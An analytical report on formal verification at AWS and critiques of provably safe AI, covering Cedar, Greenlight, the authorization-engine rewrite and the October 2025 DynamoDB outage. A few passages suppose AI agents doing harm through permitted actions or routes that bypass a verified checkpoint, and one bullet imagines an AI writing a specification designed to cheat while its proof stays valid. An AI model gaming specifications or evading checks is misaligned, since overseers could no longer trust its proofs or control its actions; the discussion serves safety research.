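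### Three difficulties that Cook concedes

When asked in February about the biggest challenges, Cook first named autoformalization, the machine translation of natural language into logic. He wants people without specialist knowledge to be able to write and understand specifications. In the podcast he agreed that getting the specification right was "by far" the hardest part of the work, and gave an example he called very simple, the rule that all data at rest must be encrypted. Before engineers can prove that a system follows this rule, they have to settle questions such as whether a toy cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it circles the world through network cables and never reaches a disk.

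His next difficulty is that groups of people struggle to agree on rules and what they mean. AWS found this when it tried to settle the details of its own policy language. Cook also describes showing a suspected bug to three engineers. One says it is a bug, the other two say it could never happen, and often only a working exploit ends the argument. Better translation would not help much here, because if two managers at the shop read the refund rule differently, no single formula can translate it correctly. De Moura also asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. He thinks a formal, public specification at least exposes the choice to scrutiny, but he doesn't claim it settles the matter.

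The last difficulty is computational. The problems these tools solve are "NP-complete if you're lucky", which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Otherwise they are undecidable, and no method can solve every case. Cook says an engineer might rename a variable from *x* to *y* and find that a proof that took three seconds now takes 400, or never finishes.

This matters least for limits on agents, because Cedar has no loops and solvers have become very good at formulas without them. Cook says AWS can reliably answer questions about customers' policies and networks in under 20 seconds. It matters more for code. To prove something about a loop, a person or tool must find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. If the refund function adds up a list of earlier refunds, one invariant is that the running total equals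 the sum of the refunds read so far. Finding invariants for harder programs used to require rare experts, but Cook says generative AI is now good at it.

### The slogans and the guarantees

In July 2026 Amazon announced long-term funding for the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that it was the largest donation in the organisation's history. Cook and his colleague Shawn Bice argued that customers, auditors and regulators find a proof easier to trust if they can inspect the tools behind it. De Moura had already warned of a conflict of interest when one company supplies both the AI and the verification. AWS is in that position because it sells AI models, a platform for agents and the services that check them, and Cook says that a lack of trust often stops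 customers from deploying AI. Open tools reduce the problem because outsiders can recheck a Lean proof, but a proof checker can't establish whether a translation from English was faithful.

Cook also told Computer Weekly that "probably correct AI isn't good enough", that people need "provably correct AI", and that proof gives "certainty that a system cannot misbehave". AWS's technical argument doesn't establish that certainty. A refund system could obey a $500 limit at the gateway and still misbehave by turning away every honest customer. Cook had been much more careful in the podcast, where he said that every proof rests on assumptions, so "you're never getting 100% assurance".

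AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further in December 2026 when he launched Greenlight, a service that turns a company's plain-language rules into enforced limits on its agents. Wheatley (*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, 2026) reports that it is still in preview. Garman argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (Mzekandaba, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, 2026). The figure is closer to 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues applied the same calculation to errors in a world model.

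It is a good argument for firm limits on actions, since the gateway applies a rule the same way every time. But it counts against AWS's checks on natural language. A check that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 answers.

Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". But Greenlight drafts some rules from a company's documents and infers others from how the company's agents have behaved, and it could misinterpret what the company wants when it does either. His claim that agents will never break their *specified* rules is easier to defend, if every action passes through the check. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also searches the rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action.

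Such a search deals with what Cook calls the scariest failures, in which an agent has permission to do something its designers never intended. He told Computer Weekly that formal verification eliminates this risk by proving that it can't exist. A solver can do that for any unintended action somebody has thought to describe. In the podcast, Cook had imagined a perfect tool that could answer any question about a program, and pointed out that after 5,000 answers, one more question might still reveal something the program's owners didn't like.

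## The sceptics' case that AWS proved conventional components

Sceptics doubt that anyone can formulate the most important questions about AI for such a tool. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. Both criticise the provable-safety proposals without mentioning AWS, so applying their arguments to AWS takes some inference.

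### The Mars lander

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, the tool guaranteed that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but the guarantee did not cover the descent itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect proofs about the software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

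The example holds up, though some details need correcting. *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, by Hupcey and Campbell, describes checks on the logic of a programmable chip in a navigation system that compared camera images of the ground with stored ones. The guarantee therefore covered even less than Dickson thought. Campbell works for the company that sells the tool, and the article's title overstates what the engineers verified.

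The 20% comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which lists 35 lost probes and puts six of them, or 17%, under software and programming errors. Nine of the 35 never started their own missions, and excluding them raises the share to 23%. But the category includes wrong commands sent from Earth, which a proof about onboard code might not catch. The failure of the European lander Schiaparelli began with a gyroscope and only later involved the software. A fifth is about right for software's share of the failures, but it probably overstates the share that a proof could have prevented.

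### Dickson's five challenges

The lander illustrates Dickson's most basic challenge, that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Self-driving cars are his main test case, because lives and a great deal of money depend on them. Engineers use formal verification to check the models inside these cars, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. Even supporters of formal methods accept the distinction. The LessWrong post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that proofs of software "buy assurance between the implementation and the spec", but none between the specification and the world.

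Dickson goes too far, however, in claiming that no engineered system has any proof of this kind. A reader of the essay pointed to ACAS X, which helps aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has since deployed it. Another reader found that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft follow the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. Engineers can evidently prove useful things about physical motion, but this proof does not establish that two aircraft will not collide.

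Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. If a model puts a temperature below 50 degrees, a proof that relies only on that limit holds whether the true value is 20 or 49. The number ranges in AWS's contracts for its ML-KEM code work in the same way. But somebody has to know that the limits are right, which is easier for arithmetic than for most of the world. A reader of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues gave the harder example of an AI system that writes code. A cautious world model must still distinguish code with an undiscovered security flaw from safe code, or the system could never run anything. Ammann would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a more conservative controller when they differ. This is sensible engineering, but it is there because the model behind the guarantee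 may be wrong.

Dickson next argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation from chatbots looks even harder to model. A chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or an email to anyone, so the modellers would not know whose minds to include. They would also struggle to define misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

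Proofs don't always need a simulation, though. In the discussion under the essay, Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a frictionless spring. Its energy, *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², never changes, where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight swings. Another reader doubted that anyone would find such neat regularities in complex neural networks, and Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail.

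Ammann suggests a shortcut of this kind for viruses. Scientists would model how each protein in a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it would miss another danger that Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. Ammann concedes that the wider screening system is too hard for now.

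Omohundro's own answer avoids the biology by having a governing body sign the DNA sequences it considers safe and synthesis machines provably refuse the rest. Refusing unsigned sequences is an access-control problem, much like those AWS works on, except that the machine must also resist physical tampering. But the governing body still has to judge, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

A model also needs a starting state, and Dickson argues that nobody could measure one in enough detail. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a model which only sets limits doesn't need a complete starting state. AWS's proofs about machine code give this limited support, since they hold whatever the rest of the memory contains. But that is because the rest of the memory doesn't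 affect the result, and few such simplifications are possible when modelling a virus in a human body.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but thinks its help with models and specifications will come too late. He takes AGI to mean AI at the level of a human expert, and human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without coming close to the models these proofs need. He therefore expects that only superintelligence would change much, and by then the danger would have arrived. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling well before superintelligence, and ARIA has since changed its plans because frontier AI advanced so quickly.

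His last challenge concerns portability. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but a proof about a machine doesn't show that the actual machine matches the one described. The actual machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Ammann replies that cryptography could tie a proof to a particular system if the hardware resists tampering, but still lists this as an open problem in ARIA's 2026 programme thesis. AWS has a mild form of the portability problem. Anyone can rerun the published proofs on the bytes of its cryptographic code, but a customer who sends a request to AWS has to trust the company to handle it with the verified version.

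### The charge of misreading

Dickson writes that advocates mostly hope to "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for AI in the physical world. Martinez Suñe commented that this was not "accurate or fair" to Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow a specification to limit the probability of harm and accept several grades of verifier. Another reader thought Dickson's essay handled the more extreme claims of Tegmark and Omohundro "somewhat reasonably", but wrongly treated Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal as much the same.

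The charge is correct about Dalrymple and colleagues but weaker against Tegmark and Omohundro, whose paper does say that an AI should release only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". Omohundro's scheme of signed sequences is much more modest.

Dickson answered that the distinction hardly matters for the threats people care about. A guarantee that a DNA synthesiser has at most a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon is of little use when one failure could be catastrophic and people are trying to cause it. He also suspected that even a 50% guarantee would need almost as detailed a model as a near-certain one, and asked readers for counterexamples. Ammann partly provides them by suggesting problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. An engineer could find it very useful to have a proof that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. But these are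 mostly not the threats Dickson had in mind, and Ammann agrees with him that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach is therefore most plausible in fields that scientists already understand well, but much of the alarm that motivates it is about other fields.

### Weights, world models and tools

Hatfield-Dodds comes from software testing, where he maintained Hypothesis, a library that generates test inputs and has about a million users. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks some of its advocates claim too much.

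His first objection is that nobody can reason formally about a model's weights. Even a small model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Engineers could treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers to simplify the problem, but then the proof would be about a different program. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 instead of 1. As an example of the difficulty in chip design, a reader of Dickson's essay cited a proof that floating-point division was correct, which took 7.5 hours to run, and said that chip designers still rely on simulation for larger designs.

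Few of the sceptics' opponents dispute this for large language models. AWS treats the model as untrusted, and Tegmark and Omohundro would replace networks with code. For a network that controls something like a power grid, Ammann hopes to use certificates, which AI would find and a small program would check. A classic example is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number falls at every step and can't fall for ever, the system must settle down, as a pendulum with friction comes to rest. The checker has to confirm that the number always falls, but this doesn't require anyone to understand why the network acts as it does.

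The design by Dalrymple and colleagues also avoids reasoning about weights alone, because it checks a system's effects against a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that its supporters "haven't actually solved the problem" and have only moved it, because they now have to show that the world model matches reality and that the verifier is sound. He would rather they listed the dangers directly and asked why each would or wouldn't occur. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect them.

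Both are right, depending on what people still have to check. After the refund proof, the shop only has to check that a one-line formula states the rule it wants, which is much easier than checking how the function behaves. But a world model that included customers, staff and fraudsters might be harder to check than the AI's own decisions.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could avoid the dangers of AI by using it only to write verified tools. He broadly favours such tools, but expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at some jobs, so the risks of those jobs would remain. The shop could verify its refund function, for example, but it has no ordinary program that judges complaints as well as a language model does. He also thinks an AI tool is too easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it for the best action, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and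 run the process in a loop.

### The argument applied to AWS

Put together, these objections give an argument against treating AWS as a precedent for provably safe AI:

1. AWS proved properties of conventional programs. People wrote them line by line, and could rewrite them when that made a proof easier.
2. The programs have digital interfaces. The authorization engine receives a request as data and answers yes or no, so a formula can describe every possible request exactly.
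3. People wrote the rules. The definitions of AES and SHA-384 were public before AWS verified its code, and customers write their own access policies.
4. None of the theorems concerned a learned model.
5. To prove that an AI system will not harm people, someone would need a formal definition of harm and an adequate model of the world. Nobody has these for the most serious threats.
6. AWS's record is therefore little evidence that such proofs are possible.

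Steps 1 to 4 come from AWS's record, and neither critic states them. Step 5 is Dickson's argument, and Hatfield-Dodds makes much the same point about biology. The conclusion is an inference, though Dickson draws a very similar one from the Mars lander.

Step 2 needs a qualification, because AWS's TLA+ models include some of the physical world, such as failing disks. The engineers let a disk fail at any point in the model and checked whether the design survived, so they did not have to predict when a disk would fail. Ammann recommends this kind of cautious modelling, and the engineers used it to find the 35-step bug in DynamoDB. But engineers know most of the ways disks and networks fail, and even so they could not use their models to predict every kind of outage. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the ways an AI system could harm someone through conversation.

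The argument is sound for an AI system's effects on the world, but it barely applies to software that AI writes. A refund function written by an AI model is still a conventional program, and people can still write the rule it must follow. A commenter on Dickson's essay suggests that guaranteed safe AI is really about "systems coded by extremely powerful developers (which happen to be AIs)". Tegmark and his team are applying this idea to the messaging app Signal, an ordinary program. Dickson himself wants engineers to keep verifying code, especially where AI may come to run power plants and water treatment. Omohundro's focus on protecting infrastructure is consistent with this, though a verified program can still do damage elsewhere, for example by triggering an unknown bug in someone else's database server.

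### Where the three readings part

Provable-safety researchers, AWS's scientists and the sceptics agree on many of the facts about formal verification. They disagree, or would have to, on these questions:

- What has to be safe? AWS has a close precedent for proving that a program obeys a rule, or that an agent takes only permitted actions. It has none for proving that everything an AI system causes will be harmless. Many of the arguments between the camps are really about this choice.
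- How much did AWS prove? Its record combines proofs about code with checked designs and tests, and only some of it shows that engineers can keep proofs valid in large systems that change.
- Who can write the specification? Provable-safety researchers expect people to define even complicated harms, with AI's help. AWS asks its customers for rules and uses a language model to translate them. Dickson thinks that for the worst threats nobody can supply an adequate definition.
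- How much harm can a verified boundary stop? AWS's approach needs dangerous actions to pass through a checkpoint in a form that a rule can recognise. An agent that does harm through permitted actions, or by a route that avoids the checkpoint, is outside the guarantee.
- Was proof the bottleneck? Everyone here expects AI to make proofs cheaper. If labour was the main thing that kept verification rare, it should now spread quickly, but if Dickson is right about models and specifications, it will spread mostly among components like those AWS has already verified.
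- What if the author wants to cheat? A reader of Dickson's essay remarked that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that followed every engineering guideline. An AI system might do the same with a formal specification, and its proof would be valid.

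## How strong AWS's record is as evidence

Most of what outsiders know about formal methods at AWS comes from its employees. They have often been frank about the limits of these methods, but they chose which projects to describe, and AWS uses its reliability to sell its services. What the record implies for AI depends on whether the work prevented failures, whether it made software easier to change, and whether another method would have done as well.

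### The payoffs AWS claims

Byron Cook sets out the business case in AWS's *An unexpected discovery*. One of his examples is the index that S3 uses to look up stored files. Engineers used to release improvements to it only three or four times a year because each one needed so much testing. The index also had a bug that the system always recovered from by itself, but the engineers couldn't find the cause for some time. They wrote a formal specification, found the bug and proved that no others of its type remained. They then began to release improvements every one to two months. Cook doesn't say whether the proof covers the code or only a model of it.

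Cook also reports that the new authorization engine is 50% faster than the old one, and that optimised cryptographic code used to need months of review before release. He thinks verified code often runs faster than the code it replaces, partly because fixing bugs makes the code faster and partly because engineers dare to optimise more.

Other teams report the bugs they caught. Bornholt and colleagues (2021) list 16 problems that their checks kept out of ShardStore, the S3 storage component, most of which could have lost or corrupted data. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports 21 bugs that AWS found by testing its permissions language. A few of these problems were in the reference models rather than the product, so the teams were also debugging their specifications.

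### Did the work prevent failures?

The best evidence is about designs. Besides the 35-step bug in DynamoDB, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes a bug in an algorithm that got past several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The engineer already knew that the algorithm had a bug, which made this a slightly easier test. In another case, two engineers separately modelled the same algorithm in quite different styles and found the same bug, so the method evidently doesn't depend on one gifted modeller.

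However, finding a bug doesn't always prevent a failure. Bernardi and colleagues point out that when engineers fix a bug, the failure it could have caused never happens, so there is almost nothing to measure. Some of the bugs might never have affected a customer, and the one in the S3 index did no visible harm while it was there.

Much of this evidence comes from testing and model checking rather than proofs. The ShardStore team used generated tests and model checking to find all 16 problems. Three of the Cedar bugs broke a property that the team later proved in Lean, but testing exposed them before the proof was complete. The record is good evidence that formal specifications help engineers find serious bugs, but weaker evidence that full proofs prevented failures in AWS's large systems.

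### Did it make change cheaper?

One release every one to two months is 6 to 12 a year, up from three or four. Cook's explanation for this large improvement is plausible, because testing had determined how often the team released. But he compares one team with its own past and doesn't report what else changed. The team might also have grown or improved its ordinary tests.

The speed gains are easier to measure, but another company could have accepted the risk and deployed the same fast RSA code without a proof.

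AWS publishes much less about the effort verification takes, but ShardStore is an exception. Two specialists in formal methods worked on it full-time for nine months, and a third for three months. The team's ordinary engineers, who had no experience with formal methods, then took over most of the work. The specifications and checks come to about 20% of the size of the code they check. Bornholt and colleagues contrast this with full verification projects, for which the reported overhead is three to ten times the size of the code.

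### Would another method have done as well?

Nobody can tell from AWS's record whether formal verification made its software more reliable, because AWS has published no comparison group of unverified components. The verified components also went through code review, testing and often simulated failures, and any of these could be why a component has worked well for years.

ShardStore's record suggests that methods that take less work than proof can work well. When its engineers published their results, they knew of no bug that had got past their checks into production, though they couldn't rule one out. The checks did miss a bug that a human reviewer caught, because the tests used such a large cache that they hardly ever ran the code for data missing from it. Cedar had a bug that could make the program run for ever. Random testing missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely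 rare, and a proof has a clear advantage for bugs like that one.

AWS also selected the evidence, because its engineers decided which components to model. They counted more than 100 TLA+ models in 2023, while S3 alone has over 300 microservices. AWS commits to publishing a report on an outage only when the effect on customers is broad and significant, so outsiders can't compare smaller failures in modelled and unmodelled components. The selection might even make the benefit look smaller than it is, because engineers tend to model the most intricate parts of a system, which would probably fail more often than the rest if nobody modelled them.

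### The outage of October 2025

A large outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, is a useful test of this record. It began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. For nearly three hours, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB there, and other services were affected until the following afternoon.

The fault was in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The outage began as follows:

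1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then fell far behind.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The first Enactor applied its old plan over the new one, because it had not repeated its check.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that plan as out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The software could not repair this state, so people had to.

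The refund function could fail in the same way. Suppose the limit is 10,000 cents, the shop has already refunded 5,000, and two requests for 4,000 arrive together. If the shop's software reads the refunded total once and uses it for both requests, the function approves both, and total refunds reach 13,000. The function's proof is still valid, because each approval was correct for the numbers the function received.

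AWS's summary doesn't mention formal models, but the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard discussed them in a conference talk (automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Howard said that AWS had many models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of the part involved in the outage. After the outage, the team built a TLA+ model with help from Amazon Q, an AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct but the code had drifted from it through small changes over the years. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model made at the design stage would not have caught the bug, though Howard said only that it would not necessarily have helped.

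A model that engineers kept up to date with the code might have done better. The team had Amazon Q compare its new model with the code that was running on the day of the failure, and the assistant found the differences that had led to it. It also flagged some differences that were deliberate simplifications in the model. After fixing the code, the engineers repeated the comparison before they switched the system back on. This is a promising way to detect when the code and its model no longer match, but a language model's comparison doesn't prove that they do match.

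AWS had not verified or modelled the component that caused the outage, so the outage was not a failure of verification. But it does count against the idea that AWS must be reliable because it uses formal methods. TLA+ had its first big success at Amazon with DynamoDB, and the same database went down because of a part that nobody had thought to model. Howard called such parts "consensus algorithms in disguise", meaning that several machines have to agree on something but the engineers don't think of the problem that way.

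AWS's methods can catch this kind of bug. In ShardStore, one task was about to delete data that another had just written but not yet registered, which is much like what happened to the DNS plan. A model checker found the problem before the code reached review. The October bug got through because AWS's checks didn't cover it.

The second part of the outage would be harder to prevent by proof. Once DynamoDB was back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its connection to every server in the region. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines to break the cycle. AWS's engineers had said in 2014 that their models could not predict a similar kind of overload. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of unavailability in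 cloud systems. A proof about the DNS software might have prevented the trigger, but the weakness in the server-management system would have remained.

### Where verified systems still fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an independent search for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines and has machine-checked proofs about its code. The researchers read the code, sent the servers duplicated and reordered messages, and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs.

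| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one command |

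Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users.

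The count of zero bugs in verified code also depends on how the bugs were classified. A Verdi server could run out of memory and crash in a function generated from verified code if another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, so Fonseca and colleagues counted this bug with the unverified code.

Most of the 11 bugs in that group made servers crash or hang. They came from ordinary wrong assumptions, for example that a request always arrives in one piece. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and none of these bugs, but its specification did not forbid repeated requests. The researchers changed seven lines of its code to switch off the protection against them, and the changed system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug. The disagreement shows that experts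 can differ about what a proof guarantees.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison needs systems checked by other techniques, to show which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The same objection applies to AWS's record. It doesn't undermine the pattern within the verified systems, though, and AWS has seen something similar. Eight of the 21 Cedar bugs were in the parser and the formatter, which read and lay out policies and have no counterpart in the Lean model.

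### What this predicts for AI-written systems

If AI models write programs along with proofs, the verified parts should have very few bugs of the kinds the proofs rule out. The remaining bugs should be mostly in the specifications, the tools and especially the code that connects a verified part to everything else. This prediction hardly depends on who wrote the verified part. In the online shop, an AI model might write a verified refund function that works in cents and then connect it to a payment system that expects dollars.

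*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes the related point that code written from a verified design is only as sound as the assumptions of the person or language model that wrote it.

AI could shift the pattern in either direction. Fonseca and colleagues thought that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, and AI could make that verification easier. But AI can also produce connecting code much faster than people can review it. Experts wrote the specifications in the study, so the share of specification bugs may well rise when people with less training, or AI models, write them. The October outage points to another risk, which is that coding agents that change a program every day could make it drift from its model in weeks instead of years. Rerunning the proofs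 on every change, as the s2n-bignum project does, prevents this drift for the properties the proofs cover.

### The data that would make the record stronger

The most useful thing AWS could publish is a list of the failures, over several years, of comparable components with and without proofs or models. The list would have to include small failures and should give each component's size, age and rate of change. *Industrial Use of TLA+* describes a comparison of roughly this kind at Intel. A chip design on which engineers had used TLA+ had the fewest bugs per line of design code, even though the unit was new. One bug in the areas they had checked reached the finished chip, which the paper attributes to an unfounded claim that two parts of the design would never interact.

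Even that comparison could mislead, because the team that adopted TLA+ may have been unusually careful. A better test would be for AWS to list the components it wants to verify and choose at random which to start with. If those then failed less often than the ones still waiting, careful teams could not explain the difference. AWS could also publish the hours spent on each project, including abandoned ones, and state in its outage reports whether the failed component had a formal model and whether the code still matched it. Howard's talk is such good evidence because it gave those last two details for one outage.

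Outsiders would also need to know how much each proof establishes. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026), in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*, note that a successful run of a verification tool indicates little about what has been achieved. Their example, a short program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, passes verification against the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 only because one line makes the verifier assume that *n* is not negative. For *n* = −5, the program returns 0 and the formula gives 10.

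Their tool traces which assumptions each proof uses and counts how many of a program's statements the specification constrains. It combines the two into a score, which is 100% when the specification constrains every statement and no proof relies on an unproved assumption. If AWS published such scores, readers could see how much of a "verified" component the proofs cover. But a program can score 100% even if its specification describes the wrong behavior.

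## Where the specification comes from

A proof cannot establish that a specification describes what people wanted, so they have to check that another way. AWS used testing when it rewrote the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that the testing took about as much effort as the specification, the code and the proofs combined.

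The engine makes more than a billion decisions a second for over 200 services. The old version, written in Java, had been in use for about a decade, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that complicated changes were safe. In 2019 they decided they needed more assurance. Customers' policies relied on the old engine's behavior, so the new one had to give the same answers.

### Reverse-engineering the rules

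An access policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies some action by some user on some resource, and may add a condition, for example that the file's name starts with "photo-". AWS's public documentation promises that an explicit deny in any policy overrides any allow. The engineers turned this promise into a formula, which reads as follows for every set of policies *P* and every request *r*:

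if some statement *s* in *P* has effect(*s*) = Deny and matches(*s*, *r*), then evaluate(*P*, *r*) = ExplicitDeny.

The other cases are also short. If no deny statement matches and some allow statement does, the answer is Allow. If nothing matches, the answer is ImplicitDeny, which also refuses the request. Most of the difficulty is in defining "matches", which requires specifying how the engine compares dates, network addresses and text.

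The engineers worked out these details by reading the old Java code and its documentation, and wrote them as a runnable program simple enough to serve as a definition. For instance, when the specification compares a file name with a pattern such as "photo-\*.jpg", it tries both ending the star's match at the current position and extending it by one character. This is easy to read, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially.

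The team could run the specification, so they gave it and the old engine the same inputs and compared the answers. Random inputs were not very useful, because a random request hardly ever matches a random policy and the engine denies it immediately. The engineers therefore wrote generators that produced policies and requests likely to match. About three person-months of this work exposed 13 differences between the early specification and the old engine, which the team corrected.

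They also proved 52 lemmas about the specification. One was the rule about denials, and another was that two stars in a row mean the same as one. A failed proof would have indicated a mistake in the specification or unexpected behavior in the old engine.

### From the specification to live traffic

The team next wrote a fast engine and proved that it met the specification. They had first considered verifying the old Java code, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable data poorly, so they wrote the new engine in Dafny. Nearly every function in the specification has a faster counterpart, with a proof that both return the same result on all inputs. The fast version of the wildcard comparison is 220 lines long, and half of those lines exist only to help the prover.

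The specification and proofs come to 11,570 lines, compared with 2,751 for the implementation. Another 1,557 lines describe the parts of Java's standard library that the engine uses, and Dafny assumes without proof that those descriptions are correct.

The engine still had to run as Java. Dafny's own compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read, so the team wrote another compiler, which translates a subset of Dafny into Java almost line by line. HCSS's *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* notes that readability mattered because many developers on the surrounding code base did not know formal methods. Authorization experts could review the new engine without learning Dafny. No proof covers the new compiler. The team tested it against Dafny's standard compilers on randomly generated programs, and found and fixed several bugs in it.

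In the last phase, through 2023, AWS ran the new engine beside the old one on live traffic and compared their answers, which is called shadow testing. It began with 0.1% of requests and moved up to 100% as differences became rarer. The team tested eight versions of the engine this way, and the last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. AWS switched to it in early 2024, four years into the project. It then kept the old engine running as the shadow for a month, saw no differences and turned it off. Average response time fell by 65%, making the new engine about three times as fast, a larger gain than the 50% Cook has cited.

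### Seven mistakes in a proved system

Shadow testing found seven kinds of mismatch between the engines, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or the tools.

One mismatch arose because the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates, which made the specification and the proofs simpler. This had seemed harmless because a policy change can take seconds to spread through AWS's systems, but the old engine did count milliseconds. If a policy allows access up to 12:00:00.200 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700, the old engine refuses it, while an engine that ignores milliseconds treats both times as 12:00:00 and allows it. Other mismatches came from rare cases of wildcard matching and from the way the engines represented Unicode text.

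The proofs correctly established that the fast code did exactly what the specification required, but the specification was wrong. The lemma about denials couldn't have exposed the mistake either, because it only covers what happens once a deny statement matches, and it holds regardless of how matching handles dates.

The earlier comparisons, 52 lemmas and a close reading of the old code had also missed these seven mistakes. Those checks were worth doing, since the first round of comparisons alone caught 13 errors. But the engineers could test only for differences they could imagine, while live traffic included whatever customers actually did.

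At AWS's rate of a billion requests a second, 10¹⁵ agreements amount to about 12 days of traffic. If they were a random sample, finding no mismatches would still be just about compatible with a true rate of three in 10¹⁵, or one wrong answer every four days. The extra month was therefore sensible. The comparison also cannot find a mistake that both engines share.

### Which tasks have a standard

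The old engine defined correct behavior for the new one, so whenever the two disagreed, the new one was wrong. Few software projects have such a reference. Chakarov and colleagues point out that most verified software instead implements a published standard, which gives engineers more careful documentation and clearer properties to prove than AWS had.

An AI model that writes or operates software may have a standard of either kind, or none. The table sorts some typical tasks.

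| Task for an AI model | What people can compare the result with | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Port an old program to a new language | The old program | Which of its mistakes to keep |
| Make a routine faster | The slow version | Whether anything besides the output matters, such as timing leaks |
| Implement a published algorithm or protocol | The published text and other implementations | What the text means where it is vague |
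| Build something new | The designer's decisions | Whether those decisions suit the users |
| Act within limits, such as a cap on refunds | The owner's written rule | Whether the rule covers the harms that matter |
| Help this customer, or do no harm | Nothing precise | Almost everything |

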